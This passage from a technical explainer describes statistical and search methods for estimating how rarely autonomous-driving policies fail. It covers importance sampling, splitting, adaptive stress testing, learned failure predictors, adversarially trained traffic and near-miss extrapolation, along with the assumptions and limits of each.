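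The team could draw some of its runs from ordinary conditions as a safeguard against missed failures. If 54 of the 540 runs are ordinary and none fails, the 3/T bound, with T counting runs instead of hours, rules out only missed failures with a combined probability above 5.6%. Ruling out a missed failure with a probability of one in a million would take 3 million ordinary runs, so guarding against missed failures still takes nearly as many runs as plain testing.

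Arief and colleagues propose training a network to mark every condition that might cause a failure, even if it also marks some safe ones. Importance sampling on the marked conditions then gives an upper bound on the failure probability. The bound is guaranteed only if making a failing condition more extreme never makes it safe, which may not be true for driving policies. TFv6, for instance, seemed to cope best with roadside objects when they stuck out furthest.

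More recent papers work on these weaknesses. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) is about sampling around several regions at once when there are many variables. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points to concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average of samples, including weighted samples, is likely to be from its true value. The standard versions require an upper limit on the weights. The weights in the example with two failure regions have no upper limit, so these versions would give no bound rather than a false one.

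### Restarting from the most dangerous moments

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. The team starts many runs and scores each by how close it comes to failing. It discards the safest runs and replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones. Each copy restarts from the moment the original run crossed a chosen danger threshold, with fresh random noise. The team repeats this with stricter thresholds until some runs fail. The failure probability is the product of the shares of runs that passed each threshold. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

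The a = 1 policy from the lane-keeping model, which never steers back to the middle, has about a 4 in 10 million chance of reaching the line, 90 cm from the middle, in a one-minute run. About a tenth of its runs stray 34 cm from the middle. About a tenth of those reach 49 cm, and about the same fraction continues from each threshold to the next, at 60, 70, 79 and 87 cm. About 40% of the runs that reach 87 cm also reach the line. Multiplying six factors of 0.1 by 0.4 gives 4 in 10 million. If the copies were independent, estimating this chance with an error of 10% would take about 39,000 runs, most of them partial, compared with 240 million plain runs.

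But the result applies only to one-minute runs. A team can't multiply it by 60 to cover an hour, because each minute of a real drive starts from wherever the last one ended. Splitting can find failures that build up during a run, because each copy keeps the car's offset and the policy's memory. It still misses failures that take longer than the run to develop, so the original runs must last an hour to cover an hour of driving.

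Splitting also needs a measure that shows a failure approaching, such as distance from the middle of the lane. The Boeing 787's software counter would not have worked as this measure, because every run has the same count at the same time, so no run is closer to failure than the others. If the policy can fail in two ways and only one gives an early warning, splitting may discard the runs heading for the other failure. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can therefore also produce estimates that are too low without any sign of a problem.

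Innes and Ramamoorthy tested splitting on a simulated motorway lane change. They wrote traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, which let them measure how close a car came to breaking each rule. Splitting gave better estimates than plain sampling or importance sampling, with fewer simulations. The only randomness came from a statistical model of errors in detecting the other vehicles.

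Norden and colleagues keep the most dangerous scenarios, change their settings slightly at random, and run them again from the beginning instead of copying runs partway through. This also works in a deterministic simulator, where a copy would only repeat the original run. In 2019 they estimated that openpilot failed once every 1,250 miles of simulated motorway driving, using about a hundredth of the simulations that plain sampling would need.

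That estimate is hard to check against real driving. People had driven more than 10 million miles with openpilot by then, which would mean about 8,000 failures at this rate, but no rigorous public statistics existed. A human driver also supervises openpilot and can prevent a crash. The method counts any run whose safety score falls below a chosen threshold as a failure, even if there is no crash.

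### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a policy to fail, without estimating how often it fails. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes it as a decision problem for an adversary that controls the surroundings. At each step, the adversary chooses an action, such as how a pedestrian accelerates or how large the sensor error is. Its reward for the step is the logarithm of that action's probability, so less likely actions reduce the total more. There is no further penalty if the car fails, but an extreme one if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total reward is the most probable failing run.

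The search often returns failures that engineers can't use. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search kept producing similar collisions, many of them unavoidable, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a car. They changed the reward to count only collisions in which the car had broken the formal driving rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. In most of the collisions found with this reward, the car broke the rules in more than a quarter of the time steps. In one, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian stepped out in front of it. A separate reward for collisions unlike the earlier ones addresses the repetition.

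*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) rewinds the simulation after a collision and reruns it with different planner settings or a more cautious driver to check whether the collision was avoidable. It rewinds only by a driver's reaction time, so it would count a collision as unavoidable if the decisive mistake came half a minute earlier. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need this check because it builds each test so that a safe response exists.

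Detailed simulators are slow, so Koren and colleagues first search for a collision in a simpler one. They then train the adversary in the detailed simulator, starting just before the collision and gradually moving the starting point back. If the adversary repeatedly fails to reproduce a collision, they reject the original as an error of the simpler simulator. In one case study, the simpler version rounded every number to one decimal place. A direct search in the detailed version took 46,800 simulation steps to find a failure. The two-stage search took 2,840 steps there, plus 57,200 faster steps in the simpler version. These searches help when a test lacks the situations that cause failure, because they explore combinations that nobody has staged. But the standard runs in this study lasted five seconds, far too short to reveal failures that build up over time.

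A list of failures doesn't give a failure rate, even if it includes the most probable one. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian in any given frame with a probability of 10%, independently of the other frames, and the car hits the pedestrian if the camera misses at least 15 frames out of 50. Any one sequence with exactly 15 misses has a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and no failing sequence is more likely. But more than two trillion sequences have exactly 15 misses, and the total chance that the car hits the pedestrian is about 1 in 13,500. That total is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing sequences, which importance sampling and splitting try to estimate.

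### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

Searching for a failure and estimating its rate also require very different amounts of testing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind measured both in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They trained one policy to drive in the racing simulator TORCS, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and another to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The finished policies failed too rarely to learn from, so the researchers used earlier versions, which failed more often, to train a network to predict failures.

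To find a failure, they draw many possible starting conditions, run the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeat. To estimate the failure rate, they use importance sampling and choose each start in proportion to the square root of its predicted failure probability. This makes a start with a predicted chance of 1% ten times more common relative to one with 0.01%. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find a failure, taken over five policies, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true value with 95% confidence.

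| Task | Plain runs | Runs with the predictor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

Finding a failure takes only one bad starting condition, but estimating the failure rate requires samples from every kind of failure. For the humanoid, the speed-up therefore drops from 3,100 for finding a failure to 34 for estimating the rate. Both figures are for particular trained policies, so a team can't use them to predict how much faster its own tests would be.

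The researchers also used the predictor to choose among 50 humanoid checkpoints. In plain testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results could not separate those 36. Using the predictor quickly exposed the weak checkpoints and led to a choice that failed less than a third as often. This reduces the risk of picking a checkpoint that passed plain testing by luck.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their method samples all the important kinds of failure, since missing one would make the estimate vary widely. Arief and colleagues later showed that this variation can stay hidden. Uesato and colleagues, however, could check their rates directly with 5 million plain driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. They acknowledge that the method isn't enough if the finished policy fails in ways unlike its earlier versions. A fault that appears only late in training is one possible example.

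### Traffic trained to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to continuous traffic. The surrounding cars normally follow a model built from recorded human driving. At critical moments, a trained neural network sets the probability that one nearby car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Each crash then gets a weight that reflects how likely the whole sequence of manoeuvres would be in normal traffic. The cars behave normally at all other times, so most steps add no noise to the weight.

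Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the non-critical steps, which made up more than 99% of the training data, and trained only on the rest. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate a simulated car's crash rate on a three-lane motorway to within 30%.

| Length of one test | Normal traffic | Total distance in normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
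|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million tests | 40 million km | 44,000 tests | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 25 million tests | 50 million km | 17,000 tests | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 9.4 million tests | 38 million km | 4,500 tests | 2,100 |
| 25 km | 1.7 million tests | 43 million km | 1,800 tests | 940 |

The number of tests needed in normal traffic is inversely proportional to the chance of a crash in each test. The total distance needed stays about the same as the tests get longer, so the crash rate per kilometre must too. This simulated car therefore shows no sign of failing more often per kilometre in longer runs, at least up to 25 km. If each test is long enough, the method can reveal failures that build up during a run, but its advantage is smaller at 25 km than at 400 m.

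Feng and colleagues also got a misleading estimate in one variant, where they collected training data with the same traffic policy they were training. The policy caused more and more crashes, which looked like progress, but the crash rate calculated from its tests was too low. Collecting the data with a fixed traffic policy solved the problem, which they confirmed by comparing against 234 million simulated tests in normal traffic.

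They then put a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimates reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. In normal traffic, each track would have needed more than 20 million tests, over 100,000 times as many, so a real car could never drive enough of them to confirm the result. The estimates would also leave out any kind of crash that the trained traffic never provoked.

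### Estimating crashes from near misses

Another approach is to record near misses, which are far more common than crashes, and extrapolate from them. Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the most dangerous encounters only. For example, a team can take every encounter in which the gap to another vehicle fell below 1 m, and measure how much further it closed. For large samples, the theory often justifies fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the gap closes by more than a further y is

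(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ is a typical amount of further closing, and the shape ξ determines how quickly more extreme values become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A crash means the gap closes by the full metre, so the team sets y to 1 m.

Suppose a car has 400 such near misses in 100,000 km and σ is 10 cm. If ξ is 0, the formula predicts one crash every 5.5 million km. If ξ is 0.1, it predicts one every 256,000 km, and if ξ is −0.1, it predicts no crashes. With 400 near misses, the 95% interval for ξ extends roughly 0.1 either side of the estimate, so the same data may be compatible with all three predictions.

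More near misses would narrow this range, but only if crashes are more extreme versions of the same encounters. Rare, difficult situations can produce crashes of a different kind. The policy that doesn't brake for a mattress may keep a safe distance from every car it sees, so its near misses don't reveal the fault. If it meets a mattress every 200,000 km, 100,000 km of driving has a 61% chance of including none. The curve could predict one crash in 5.5 million km while the mattresses alone cause 27 times as many.

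Near-miss data can come from trained traffic as well as normal driving. After weighting, the trained traffic of Feng and colleagues produced distributions of gaps and times to collision similar to those in normal traffic. Teams can therefore collect the data with less driving, but this doesn't show that extrapolating from them gives the right crash rate. Near misses help when a team has too little driving to see crashes. They can't reveal failures in situations the test leaves out, and they reveal a problem that builds up slowly only if the runs are long enough for the gaps to start shrinking.

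### What every method takes as given

All the rates in these simulations depend on a model of how often each situation occurs. Norden and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning it is correct on average for their traffic model. They also describe building such a model as a challenging open problem. If the model makes sudden cut-ins half as common as they really are, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be half the true rate, however many runs the team adds.

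Simulator errors can hide failures as well as create false ones. The two-stage search by Koren and colleagues can reject a collision that happens only in the simpler simulator. But if a fault appears only in the detailed simulator, the first stage may never find a similar collision for the second to start from. Similarly, Innes and Ramamoorthy's model of sensor errors was trained on real sensor data and may not reproduce errors missing from that data.

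A search also can't find failures that depend on something it doesn't vary. Uesato and colleagues varied only the shape of the track in their driving task. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the road layout, but not the weather. Waymo's cars had a fault that made them move off again beside stopped school buses. None of the methods would have found it unless the simulator included a stopped school bus and the test counted moving off as a failure.
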